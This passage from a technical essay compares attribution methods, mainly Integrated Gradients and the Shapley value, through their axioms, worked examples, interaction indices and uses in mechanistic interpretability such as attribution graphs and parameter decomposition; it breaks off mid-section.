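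Unit invariance can also be used to argue against single-path methods. If scores should not depend on whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, perhaps they should also stay the same when a square plot is described by its area instead of its side length. That change alters IG's scores but not the Shapley value's. No single monotone path can satisfy both this stricter requirement and symmetry, because symmetry requires the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ to be the diagonal, which is IG's path.

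A defender of IG can reply that a change of units preserves midpoints. Halfway between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as halfway between 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Switching from the side of a square plot to its area does not preserve midpoints, because a plot with half the side has a quarter of the area. IG relies on the relative spacing between values, so it makes sense to require invariance only under changes that preserve that spacing. This argument is convincing for temperature but much less so for a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5, where the distance from 1 to 2 may have no fixed relation to the distance from 4 to 5.

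Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that IG is unique among all baseline methods, including those that average over paths, if one adds proportionality or symmetric monotonicity to suitable sets of the other axioms. They still think it unlikely that one attribution method is best for every purpose, and they regard the axioms that single out IG as a guide to when it is preferable.

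## Dividing a joint effect: proportionality, symmetric monotonicity and rules for products

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that IG and the baseline Shapley value agree for every baseline and input exactly when $f$ is a sum of terms that each either involve a single feature or are a product of features with all exponents equal to 1. So they agree on $x_1x_2+x_1^5$ but not on $x_1^2x_2$.

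In the running example, a firm buys a part abroad, and its spending is the product of the amount, the foreign price and the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Both methods attribute about 8.6 of the increase of 86 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. On this class of functions, additivity, dummy, affine scale invariance, indifference to the labels of the features and a sign condition close to non-decreasing positivity are enough to leave only one method.

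Trained networks rarely belong to this class. For functions outside it, IG and the Shapley value divide joint effects differently, and the axioms that distinguish the two methods are rules for dividing a joint effect.

### Proportionality

Suppose the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features, so $f(x)=G(x_1+\dots+x_n)$. Proportionality requires the score of each feature $i$ to be $cx_i$, with the same constant $c$ for every feature. The idea comes from cost sharing. If several households draw water from one pipe and the cost depends only on the total volume, each should pay the same price per litre.

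The function $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ rises from 0 to 27 between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(2,1)$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line, both partial derivatives are $3(3\alpha)^2=27\alpha^2$, which integrates to 9. IG multiplies this by each feature's change and gives $(18,9)$. For the Shapley value, feature 1 adds 8 if it is changed first and $27-1=26$ if second, which averages to 17. Feature 2 adds 1 or 19, which averages to 10, so the Shapley scores are $(17,10)$. Per unit of input, that is 8.5 for feature 1 and 10 for feature 2, although the output depends only on the sum $x_1+x_2$.

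The Shapley value's unequal credit per unit has the awkward consequence that splitting one feature can change another's score. Suppose an engineer splits the first feature into two columns with a value of 1 each, as when a bank records a customer's debt by lender instead of as one total. The model now has three interchangeable features, and the Shapley value gives each of them 9, so the second feature's score drops from 10 to 9. IG gives the second feature 9 both before and after the split.

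Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only baseline method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. Sundararajan and Najmi earlier stated a similar result that included dummy and symmetry but not non-decreasing positivity.

It may seem odd that a rule about functions of a sum can settle the scores of every other function. Affine scale invariance does much of the work, because it extends the rule to weighted sums. For instance, $(2x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(1,1)$ is the same problem as $(z+x_2)^3$ at $(2,1)$, with $z=2x_1$, so its scores must be $(18,9)$. Powers of weighted sums can then be combined into any polynomial. For the example that has separated the two methods since the start,

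$$x_1^2x_2=\tfrac16\bigl[(2x_1+x_2)^3-2(x_1+x_2)^3-6x_1^3+x_2^3\bigr].$$

At $(1,1)$ the four terms in the bracket have the scores $(18,9)$, $-(8,8)$, $-(6,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They add up to $(4,2)$, and dividing by 6 gives IG's $(2/3,1/3)$. If we replace $(18,9)$ with the Shapley value's $(17,10)$, the same calculation gives $(1/2,1/2)$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible in cost sharing than in machine learning. It suits contributions of one kind, such as dollars paid into a common fund, whereas features such as age and income have different units. But many models weight features and add them. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability through an S-shaped curve, so with affine scale invariance the axiom applies to it directly. Suppose the intercept is zero and two features add 6 and 3 to the log-odds. The probability rises from 0.5 to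 0.9999. IG divides the rise two to one, into 0.33 and 0.17, which matches how a statistician would read the coefficients. The Shapley value gives 0.27 and 0.23, which is also reasonable, since either feature alone would have raised the probability above 0.95.

### Symmetric monotonicity

Another axiom compares slopes. Symmetric monotonicity requires, for any two functions $f$ and $g$ and any two features $i$ and $j$ that differ between baseline and input, that

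$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\le\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\ \text{ throughout the box}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{A_i(x,x',f)}{x_i-x_i'}\le\frac{A_j(x,x',g)}{x_j-x_j'}.$$

A feature that does not differ from its baseline gets zero. When $f$ and $g$ are the same function, the axiom means that a feature with a steeper slope everywhere gets a higher score per unit of change. When $i$ and $j$ are the same feature, it is ordinary monotonicity, which the baseline Shapley value also satisfies. The baseline Shapley value fails only when the axiom compares different features. In $(x_1+x_2)^3$, for example, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the scores per unit must be equal, but the baseline Shapley value gives 8.5 and 10. By the same reasoning, symmetric monotonicity implies proportionality for any smooth function of a sum.

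Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, it singles out IG among all methods for analytic functions, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show by adapting a 1985 proof by the economist H. Peyton Young. The list needs neither symmetry nor affine scale invariance. Two steps of the argument are enough to fix the scores of $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$:

1. The slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ is $x_2^2$. The slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$ is also $x_2^2$, so the two scores must be equal. The second function depends on $x_2$ alone, which therefore gets the whole output of $1/3$. So $x_1$ gets $1/3$ of $x_1x_2^2$, and completeness leaves $2/3$ for $x_2$.
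2. The slope of $x_1^2x_2$ in $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, and so is the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_2$. The score of $x_1$ in $x_1^2x_2$ must therefore be $2/3$.

The Shapley value breaks the axiom at step 1, where it gives the two features $1/2$ and $1/3$ in spite of their equal slopes.

The general proof repeats this exchange, each time lowering one feature's exponent and raising another's, until it reaches products whose scores are already known. Linearity extends the result to polynomials. For any other analytic function, the proof bounds the function's slope between the slopes of two polynomials, and monotonicity then bounds the score. Networks with ReLU units need one more condition, which can be non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that compares small finite steps instead of derivatives.

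The objection is that the axiom measures a feature's effect by the slope. This makes sense for a dose or the brightness of a pixel, which can take values between baseline and input. It makes much less sense for a diploma, which an applicant either has or lacks. The slope between 0 and 1 then describes applicants with half a diploma, and the training data don't determine how the model should treat them. For tree ensembles, whose output is a step function, the slope is zero or undefined everywhere, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that IG does not apply to them.

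### Products of powers

Since the proof comes down to products of powers, one can also take the division of a product as the axiom. Let $f(x)=x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_n^{m_n}$ with a zero baseline, and let $M=m_1+\dots+m_n$. At the point $\alpha x$ on the straight line, the slope in feature $i$ is $m_i\alpha^{M-1}f(x)/x_i$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{m_i\,\alpha^{M-1}f(x)}{x_i}\,d\alpha=\frac{m_i}{M}\,f(x).$$

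IG divides the effect of such a product in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate the difference with $(x_1-x_1')^{100}(x_2-x_2')$, which equals $2^{101}$ when each feature is 2 above its baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature half of this output, while IG gives $100/101$ of it to the first feature and $1/101$ to the second.

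The same rule explains the scores for $(x_1+x_2)^3$. At $(2,1)$, the terms of the expansion $x_1^3+3x_1^2x_2+3x_1x_2^2+x_2^3$ are 8, 12, 6 and 1. IG splits the 12 into 8 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, and the 6 into 2 and 4, so the totals are 18 and 9.

To get from products to other functions, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add a continuity condition. A function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline are sums of such products, and the condition requires the scores of these polynomials to approach the scores of the function. With linearity, this characterizes IG. They state the result for all analytic functions, which is too broad. The Taylor series of the logistic curve around 0 converges only up to a distance of $\pi$. At an input of 6, the polynomials' outputs diverge, so by completeness their scores do too, and IG itself fails the condition. The result holds for functions whose Taylor series converge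 on a region somewhat larger than the box.

Two arguments support the equal split, even though it looks silly with an exponent of 100. First, if either feature is at its baseline, the output is zero whatever the other feature's value, so in that sense both are equally necessary. Second, if $x_1$ is a yes/no feature coded as 0 or 1, then $x_1^{100}$ equals $x_1$ for every input that can occur. The exponent then affects only how the network behaves between 0 and 1, and it's hard to see why an applicant's explanation should depend on that.

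### Demand monotonicity

The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, an axiom that IG fails. It requires that if $f$ never falls as feature $i$ rises, then raising $x_i$, with everything else fixed, never lowers the score of feature $i$.

Suppose a workshop has $x_1$ bicycle frames and $x_2$ pairs of wheels, so it can build $\min(x_1,x_2)$ bicycles, and the baseline is $(0,0)$. With one frame and three pairs of wheels it builds one bicycle, and IG gives the frames a score of 1 because they are in short supply. With four frames and three pairs of wheels it builds three bicycles, but now the wheels are in short supply, so IG gives the wheels 3 and the frames 0. Adding frames has lowered their IG score from 1 to 0, while their Shapley score rises from $1/2$ to $3/2$. IG's score can be defended, since at $(4,3)$ one more frame would add nothing, but anyone who tracked the score over time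 would conclude that frames had become useless.

Sundararajan and Najmi state that the baseline Shapley value is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity, linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance and symmetry, along with some technical conditions. Their proof borrows from cost sharing in the same way their IG result does, so it is safest to add non-decreasing positivity to these conditions too.

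They show that the conditional Shapley value fails the axiom, using $f=100x+y$ and three equally common data points $(x,y)$, namely $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. When the input changes from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the score of $y$ falls from about 16.1 to about $-7.9$, although the model's output rises with $y$. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$ in these data, so knowing that $y=0$ raises the expected output.

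*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) shows that no additive cost-sharing method that satisfies dummy can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity. The paper considers four further axioms for such methods: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality (which it calls average cost pricing) and a cap on what anyone pays when all the goods are of one kind. Three pairs of these axioms each characterize a known method or family of methods, and no other combination can be satisfied.

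| Method | Scores for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(2,1)$ | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Proportionality | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley (IG) | 18, 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Random-order methods (scores for Shapley) | 17, 10 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serial cost sharing | 23, 4 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Serial cost sharing raises all features at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its own value. In the example, both features rise to 1 together and split the first 8 equally. The first feature then rises alone and receives the remaining 19. Whether two features rise at the same speed depends on their units, so the method fails scale invariance. It is therefore a poor choice for a model whose features include age and income, though it could suit one whose features are all amounts of the same thing.

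So a method that satisfies additivity, dummy and scale invariance can satisfy proportionality or demand monotonicity, but not both. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Here the preference can at least be based on how people will use the scores. Demand monotonicity matters more if a customer will compare explanations before and after paying off a debt, because a score that moves the wrong way will mislead them. Proportionality matters more if the features are parts of one quantity that was split into columns more or less arbitrarily.

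### Scoring the pair

All these rules divide a joint effect among the features that produced it. One could instead give the pair a score of its own. IG and the Shapley value both give each feature $1/2$ in each of three example functions with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$.

| Function | Single scores | $x_1$ by itself | $x_2$ by itself | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
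| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | $-1$ |

The pair's score is $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$, the part of the change that neither feature produces by itself. In $x_1x_2$, setting either feature to zero makes the output zero. In the average, each feature contributes half of the output regardless of the other. In the last function, either feature alone produces the full output, so the pair's score corrects for counting the same effect twice. These functions all have the attributions $(1/2,1/2)$, so a reader can't distinguish them from the attributions alone.

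Lundstrom and Razaviyayn generalized this to any number of continuous features in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023). They define the synergy function of a group $S$ as

$$h_S(x)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(x_T;\,x'_{N\setminus T}).$$

The synergy of a group $S$ depends only on the features in $S$ and is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline. The synergies of all nonempty groups add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, and no other decomposition has these properties. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(2,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the first feature has a synergy of 8, the second has 1 and the pair has 18. Linearity, dummy and completeness assign the 8 to the first feature and the 1 to the second, so methods that satisfy these axioms can differ only in how they divide the 18. The Shapley value divides it into 9 and 9, IG into 10 and 8, and serial cost sharing into 15 and 3. Reporting the three synergies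 separately avoids having to choose a division.

### Too many groups

Scoring every nonempty group of ten features gives 1,023 scores, which is too many to read. Practical methods therefore score only groups of up to $k$ features, so they again need a rule for allocating the effects of larger groups.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) settle this in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* with an axiom they call interaction distribution. It applies to functions that model a pure interaction, which return a constant when all the features in a set $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. For such a function, any group strictly inside $T$ with fewer than $k$ members must get a score of zero. Exactly one index satisfies this axiom together with linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. The proof uses unanimity games, as Shapley's does. For a pure interaction, the index gives the whole score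 to $T$ if $T$ has fewer than $k$ members, and otherwise divides it equally among the subgroups of $T$ of size $k$. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with $k=2$, each pair gets $1/3$. When $k=1$, the new axiom has no effect and the index is the Shapley value.

The equal shares depend on symmetry. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the index is an average over the orders in which features can arrive, and that weighting these orders differently preserves efficiency. If features always arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, the pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$ gets all of $x_1x_2x_3$.

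*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead requires the summed scores of all the groups present to predict the model's output as closely as possible. It chooses the scores by a weighted least-squares fit over all combinations of present and absent features, with an exact match when all features are present and when none are. Many weightings are possible, but according to *SHAP-IQ* (2023), a paper on estimating such indices, only one index of this kind also satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency. *SHAP-IQ* also repeats a criticism from *Faith-Shap* that interaction distribution favours the largest groups allowed.

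The two indices can lead to opposite conclusions. Take a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two are present, and let $k=2$. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that the Shapley-Taylor index gives every single feature 0 and every pair $1/3$. They conclude that majority is entirely a matter of interaction, which they find intuitive. Working out Faith-Shap's least-squares fit for the same function gives every single feature $1/3$ and every pair 0. The true output is 0 for one feature and 1 for two. The Faith-Shap scores predict $1/3$ and $2/3$, and the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 0 and $1/3$. Over the six partial combinations, the squared errors add up to $2/3$ for Faith-Shap and $4/3$ for Shapley-Taylor.

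However, scores that fit the model well can have the wrong sign. In $x_1+x_2+x_3+12x_1x_2x_3$, each feature adds 1 when present alone. Shapley-Taylor gives 1 to each feature and 4 to each pair, whereas Faith-Shap gives $-1$ and 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues raised this objection against an older measure, the Shapley interaction index, which does not satisfy efficiency. Its single-feature scores are also $-1$ here if one computes them by subtracting half of each of a feature's pair scores from its Shapley value. (Their paper gives the formula as $1-c/3$ for a coefficient $c$ on the triple product, but its own definition leads to $1-c/6$.) Still, the Shapley-Taylor scores predict an output of 6 when two features are present, and the true output is 2.

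Faith-Shap is therefore the better choice for predicting what happens when features are removed. Shapley-Taylor is better for seeing what a feature does when added to the baseline. But with $k=2$, each of its single-feature scores only compares the baseline with the baseline plus that feature. For images, the second input is a black picture with a single pixel lit, and the network's output on it may mean very little.

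Pair scores reveal interactions that single-feature scores miss. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index to a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In a review containing the phrase "won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the output. In a network that answers questions about a paragraph, the index matched "percentage" in the question with "percent" in the text. In a random forest that predicts house prices, most of the influential pairs had scores opposite in sign to those of their members, which they attributed to correlated features.

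Interactions are still slow to compute. An image of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs, and the exact index requires exponentially many evaluations of the model. For the two language tasks, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used IG to pick a few influential words and then looked for interactions among those. This shortcut can discard the features that interact most. In $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, each feature alone adds 1 and their interaction subtracts 2, so IG and the Shapley value both give each feature a score of zero, and the shortcut drops both features before looking for interactions.

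## Consistency under rotation: attribution between the layers of a network

All the rules so far govern how to divide credit among features that somebody has already chosen. With a loan application the choice is easy, because the fields on the form are the features. But researchers who want to measure how strongly the variables in one hidden layer of a network drive those in the next must first decide what the variables are.

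According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), IG, SHAP and LIME came out of attempts to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers instead study a network's computation to learn how it solves a whole class of problems. The obvious parts to study are neurons, attention heads (which move information between word positions) and layers, but none of these works well as a unit of explanation. Individual neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

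So researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A layer with two neurons has an activation vector $(a_1,a_2)$, a point in a plane, and any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as axes. If we rotate the axes and adjust the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function. Some layers have special axes because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But the residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no obvious special axes. Some neurons also respond to unrelated things, which suggests that even special axes needn't be meaningful.

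### All the credit to the active direction

*Interpretability*, the essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that defends IG, adds consistency under coordinate transformations to the axioms of implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity. If the axes of the source layer are rotated so that the activation vector lies along the first axis, the first coordinate must get all the attribution and the others none. The reasoning is that inactive coordinates can't have influenced anything. This assumes a baseline of zero; with another baseline, the difference between activation and baseline replaces the activation vector. The axes of the target layer need no new axiom, because a rotated target variable is a weighted sum of the old ones and linearity covers it.

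To see which methods pass, we need the score of a direction that may not be one of the original axes. For a curve $\gamma$ from the baseline to the activation, the score of a unit vector $v$ is

$$s(v)=\int_0^1\bigl(\nabla f(\gamma(t))\cdot v\bigr)\bigl(\gamma'(t)\cdot v\bigr)\,dt.$$

The second factor is the speed at which the curve moves in the direction $v$. On the straight line this speed is constant, and it is zero if $v$ is perpendicular to the activation. IG therefore always gives these inactive directions a score of zero.

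Other curves don't. Let the activation be $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$, and define the rotated coordinates $b_1=(a_1+a_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b_2=(a_1-a_2)/\sqrt2$. In these coordinates the activation is $(\sqrt2,0)$, so $b_2$ is inactive. Let the variable in the next layer be $f=b_1b_2^2$. It is 0 at both ends, and the straight line gives both coordinates a score of 0. Now take the path that raises $a_1$ first and then $a_2$:

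| Stretch, in the old coordinates | Change in $f$ | Share of $b_1$ | Share of $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ | $\sqrt2/4$ | $\sqrt2/12$ | $\sqrt2/6$ |
| $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | $-\sqrt2/4$ | $\sqrt2/12$ | $-\sqrt2/3$ |
| Total | 0 | $\sqrt2/6$ | $-\sqrt2/6$ |

The path that raises $a_2$ first gives the same totals, because it only flips the sign of $b_2$, which is squared in $f$. Averaging the two paths, as the Shapley value does, therefore gives the inactive direction a score of $-\sqrt2/6$, or about $-0.24$.

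To rule out every curve other than the straight line, the essay's proof sketch uses a function with a narrow ridge along the line from baseline to activation. Let $u$ be the distance travelled in the direction of the activation, $w$ the distance from the line, and $f=u\,e^{-zw^2}$ for some positive constant $z$. On the line, $f$ equals $u$. The essay argues that any other monotone path gives some inactive direction a positive score, and that no other path in an average can cancel that score.

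Along a path that is monotone in the old coordinates, the active coordinate $u$ never falls, and its score is $\int e^{-zw^2}du$. This equals the full change in $f$ if the path stays on the line and is smaller if the path leaves it. By completeness, the shortfall goes to the inactive directions. Averaging over paths doesn't cancel it, because no monotone path gives $u$ more than the full amount. With $z=1$ and the path in the table, $u$ gets about 1.21 of the total of 1.41 and the inactive direction gets 0.20.

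### Does the curve change with the axes?

The calculation used paths along the old axes but scored them in the new coordinates. Someone who wanted Shapley values for $b_1$ and $b_2$ would instead start again with $b_1$ and $b_2$ as the players. The second player is 0 in both the baseline and the activation, so switching it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, and the Shapley value passes the test.

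Every other monotone path method also satisfies the fifth axiom if we recompute it in the new basis, because these methods give zero to any coordinate that equals its baseline. Under this reading, the axiom rules out no method that satisfies the first four axioms and non-decreasing positivity. It singles out IG only if the method must follow the same curve through activation space in every basis.

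Stating that requirement explicitly makes the argument shorter than the essay's. If the curve is the same in every basis and monotone in every basis, then it is monotone in the basis whose first axis lies along the activation. In that basis, all the other coordinates start and end at zero, so they stay at zero throughout, and the curve is the straight line. The same argument works for averages of curves if each curve has to meet the condition.

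The requirement seems reasonable because a curve is a list of activation states at which the method tests the rest of the network, and it would be odd for our notation to determine which states we test. In the example, the network may never reach the state $(1,0)$ in normal use, and according to the essay, methods that handle rotations badly can take the network out of the region its activations usually occupy. The requirement also helps a team that is still searching for a good set of axes. With IG, the team can compute the average gradient $G$ along the line once, then score any direction $v$ as $(v\cdot a)(v\cdot G)$.

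However, the players in a Shapley calculation are things one could remove, and a rotation changes what those things are. Removing $a_2$ and removing $b_2$ are different experiments, so it isn't surprising that they produce different states. Also, once somebody has found directions that correspond to recognizable concepts, the axes are no longer arbitrary. The argument from rotation seems most convincing early in an investigation, before anyone knows which directions are meaningful.

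### Baselines, layers and data

The essay describes three further problems, the first of which is how to choose the baseline. Zero seems the natural choice, and the main alternative is the average activation over the training data. But many researchers treat a layer's bias as one more activation with the constant value 1, and it isn't clear whether a zero baseline should set that to zero too.

With either choice, attributions can fail to add up across layers, because one layer's baseline may not produce the next layer's baseline. Suppose an activation $a$ is 0 on half the data and 2 on the other half, and the next layer computes $h=a^2$. The average baselines are 1 for $a$ and 2 for $h$, but $a=1$ gives $h=1$. At $a=2$, the attribution from the first layer to $h$ therefore sums to $4-1=3$, whereas $h$ is only $4-2=2$ above its own baseline. A zero baseline has the same problem with sigmoid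 units, which output $1/2$ at zero.

The third problem is how to combine attributions from many inputs. On a single input, the axiom has an almost trivial consequence, as one of the researchers conceded in the discussion below the essay. The direction that mattered in a layer is always the direction in which the activation pointed. Every activation vector would then be its own feature, and we would learn nothing about how the network reuses a small set of directions on different inputs. So the researchers had to average over a dataset, and a plain average can hide a strong connection. If a feature scores $+1$ on half the inputs and $-1$ on the rest, its average is 0.

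The essay settles on the root mean square, which is 1 in this case. This measure fails completeness. If two features score $(2,-1)$ on one input and $(-1,2)$ on another, the output changes by 1 each time, but the features' root mean squares are about 1.58 each, which do not add up to 1. The essay reports no case in which an obviously important connection got a score of zero, at least with well-chosen axes.

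One commenter rejected completeness and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The person who replied said that scores hardly count as attributions unless something bounds them, but wasn't very confident and pointed out that the title only calls IG "decent". Another commenter asked whether IG was just slower than ablation, which means setting a feature to its baseline and watching what happens. IG is slower for one connection. But if each layer has $d$ features, measuring how every connection between two layers affects the model's loss takes $d^2$ runs with ablation, and $d$ times the number of steps on the line with IG. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, ablation takes a million runs and IG takes 50,000.

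### Shifting the origin

Rotation changes the direction of the axes, but their origin can be just as arbitrary. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) addressed this with an earlier axiom, input invariance, which requires an attribution to be no more sensitive to a transformation of the input than the model is.

Their test adds a constant vector $m$ to every input and changes the bias of each first-layer neuron from $b$ to $b-w^{\top}m$, where $w$ holds the neuron's weights. The two changes cancel, so the two networks have the same weights, gradients and output for each pair of corresponding inputs. Their attributions should therefore match, but IG with a zero baseline can fail this test. Let $f=3x_1+x_2$ with input $(1,1)$, for which IG gives $(3,1)$. Subtracting 1 from the first feature of every input changes this input to $(0,1)$ and the function to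 $3x_1+x_2+3$. IG then gives $(0,1)$, so the first feature loses all its credit only because the data are stored differently.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1, and built an equivalent network for pixels between $-1$ and 0. Plain gradients gave identical attribution maps for the two networks, but the gradient multiplied by the input and IG with a zero baseline did not. IG did give identical maps when the baseline was a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the dataset, because that value moves with the shift. With this baseline, IG still failed when the shift was a chequered pattern instead of a constant grey. They also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that made several methods, including IG with either baseline, show the cat as the explanation for a digit. A person would notice the cat, but the same manipulation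 would be harder to spot in a model that handles sound or text.

These failures come from the baseline more than from IG. As with the switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the scores match if the baseline moves with the input, but a default baseline often doesn't. This matters even more in a hidden layer, where one can add a constant to the activations and subtract it again in the next layer's bias, and where there is usually no equivalent of a black image to represent "nothing here".

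### Attribution graphs

Much of the work since then has avoided choosing among path methods by changing the function being explained. If the function is linear, $f=w_1a_1+\dots+w_na_n$, then completeness, dummy and linearity allow only one attribution to each $a_i$, which is $w_ia_i$ for a zero baseline. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) applied this approach to GPT-2 Small, a small language model, by inserting modules that make most of the computation strictly linear, so the effect of each part can be computed without approximation.

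In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did the same on a larger scale. A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP blocks, which process each word's position separately. They trained cross-layer transcoders to imitate the MLP blocks with millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at any position. For a given prompt, they then froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the scaling factors that keep activations in range. They also added correction terms so that the substitute model reproduced the original's activations exactly on that prompt.

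With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features' activations. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ gets the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$. The incoming edges sum to the input of $t$. Ameisen and colleagues call attribution in this setting "well-defined", and it is, since the dispute over paths has nothing left to act on. A zero baseline is also easier to defend here than in a raw layer, because a feature at zero is simply off.

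However, freezing an attention weight means deciding in advance that it gets no credit for an effect it produces jointly with the value it multiplies. Suppose that a position reads a value of 5 with an attention weight of 0.8, so the result is their product, 4. IG and the Shapley value would both assign 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, whereas freezing the weight assigns all 4 to the value.

In one of the team's own examples, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence on the output. The team suspects that "National" matters mainly by steering attention, which the graph leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of the attention patterns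 to these graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from attention itself. Its method looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of words, and needs only one run of the original model.

The substitute model may also reach the same answer by a different mechanism. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The team therefore checked its graphs by perturbing features, and the effects mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs. The scores are unique for the frozen model, but how well they describe the original has to be tested empirically.

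### From gradients to learned importance

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of components so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Finding these components requires measuring how much each one matters on each input. The first method of this kind, described in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), used gradient attributions. It ranked the components by attribution, kept the top few, and trained the components so that those few reproduced the network's original output.

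Within months, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the attributions. They gave cost and fragile settings as reasons, and also that gradient-based attributions are often poor approximations of how much a component really matters. In place of the attribution they put a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, which measures how far one can ablate component $c$ without changing the output. Each component is multiplied by a mask

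$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1,$$

and the output has to stay approximately the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. A component with importance 1 always stays in full. One with importance 0 can be removed wholly or partly, alone or together with others. Since nobody can test every combination, the method draws the $r_c$ at random during training. A small network learns to predict the importances, and a penalty pushes them towards zero.

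This is a different kind of quantity from an attribution, as three functions from the last section show when the masks act on two features that both equal 1. For $x_1x_2$, the output stays at 1 only if both masks are 1, so both importances are 1. The average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ gives the same result. For $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, the output is $1-(1-m_1)(1-m_2)$, and one full mask is enough, so the smallest importances are $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The importances fail completeness in the first two cases, where they add up to 2, and symmetry in the third. But they show that the features in the third function can substitute for each other, whereas IG and the Shapley value give $(1/2,1/2)$ for all three functions.

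The 2025 method worked on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) scales the idea up to a language model with 67 million parameters. Random ablations proved too easy a test, so the new version also searches for the combination of ablations that does the most damage. The researchers point out that because they work with parameters, they don't have to choose a baseline for the activations.

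One of their case studies uses the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Six components were enough to produce this prediction with everything else switched off, and they raised the probability to 0.895. These six seemed to explain the prediction through two short pathways, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" forward and the other predicting a pronoun after the verb. But worst-case ablation of the other components cut the probability to less than 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand such ablations contained 150 components, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six could produce "her" but couldn't suppress the other computations that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same flaw affects much of the earlier work that finds subnetworks by masking.

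Their own decomposition doesn't fully meet the definition either. After a 20-step search for a harmful ablation, the divergence between the ablated and original models' predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. They doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can always exploit random interference from parts that play almost no role.

Gradient attributions have meanwhile come back for a narrower job. The learned importances select the components, and gradients measure the connections between them:

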